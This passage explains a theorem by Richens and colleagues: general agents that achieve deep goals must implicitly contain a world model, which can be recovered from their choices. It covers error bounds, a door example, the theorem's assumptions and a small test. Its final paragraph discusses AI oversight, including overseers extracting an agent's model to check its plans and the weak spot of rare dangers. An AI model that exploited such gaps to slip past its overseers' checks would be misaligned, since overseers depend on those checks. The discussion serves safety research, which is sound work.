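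A goal in the theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in sequence. The theorem requires that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

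A simplified example shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30% of the time, and the agent must choose between two goals: having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or more than k times. Its first action indicates which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30. An observer who offers this choice for every value of k can see where the agent switches and infer that the door opens about 30% of the time, without pushing the door or looking inside the agent.

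For an outcome with a true probability P, the theorem limits the error in the recovered probability to

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

These are the limits for an agent that always does as well as possible, so that δ is 0:

| Depth of goals | Largest error when P is 30% | Largest error when P is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 0.14 points |
| 10,000 | 0.65 points | 0.014 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 points | 0.0014 points |

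The last column matters most for rare dangers. For an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the possible error at a depth of 10,000 is still larger than the probability itself. The formula guarantees that the agent can distinguish such an outcome from an impossible one only if it can handle goals with about 20,000 sub-goals in a row. For nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues give a tighter error bound that shrinks roughly as 1/n, but this still requires a depth in the thousands or more. They point out that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn unlikely transitions at all, so an agent can be very capable in general without having learned about a rare event that would ruin it.

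The agent's success rate matters less than the depth of its goals. The limits in the table grow by about 40% if the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, and tenfold if it succeeds a hundredth as often. Deeper goals can offset this increase.

A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from its policy. Depth matters because, in the door example, the agent can't answer questions about 100 pushes without some grasp of how often the door opens.

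Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem does not rule out model-free learning. It applies to agents that achieve many different goals, so it does not cover BBF, which learns to maximise the score in one game. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy may contain enough information to reconstruct a model even if the agent never compares possible futures before acting. By the usual definition, such an agent would still be model-free and would have no foresight.

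They come close to the conclusion of the argument from easy practice when they remark that an agent that had to achieve such goals without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it, would have to satisfy the theorem's condition and would therefore need a world model. But this claim is about knowledge, so it fits the narrower conclusion better than the one about foresight.

The proof does not cover tasks in which a single attempt can end in permanent disaster, because it assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state by some sequence of actions. A dead animal or a melted reactor cannot return to its earlier state. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the number of states is finite, and that the probabilities never change. A different proof might do without some of these assumptions.

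The theorem undermines the hope that a general agent trained without an explicit model would know too little about the world to be dangerous. Richens and colleagues also see a benefit for safety, since overseers could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. Their method works in an environment with 20 states, and they leave a version for large systems to future work. Even with such a version, overseers would have to check rare dangers separately, because the extracted model is most likely to get those wrong.
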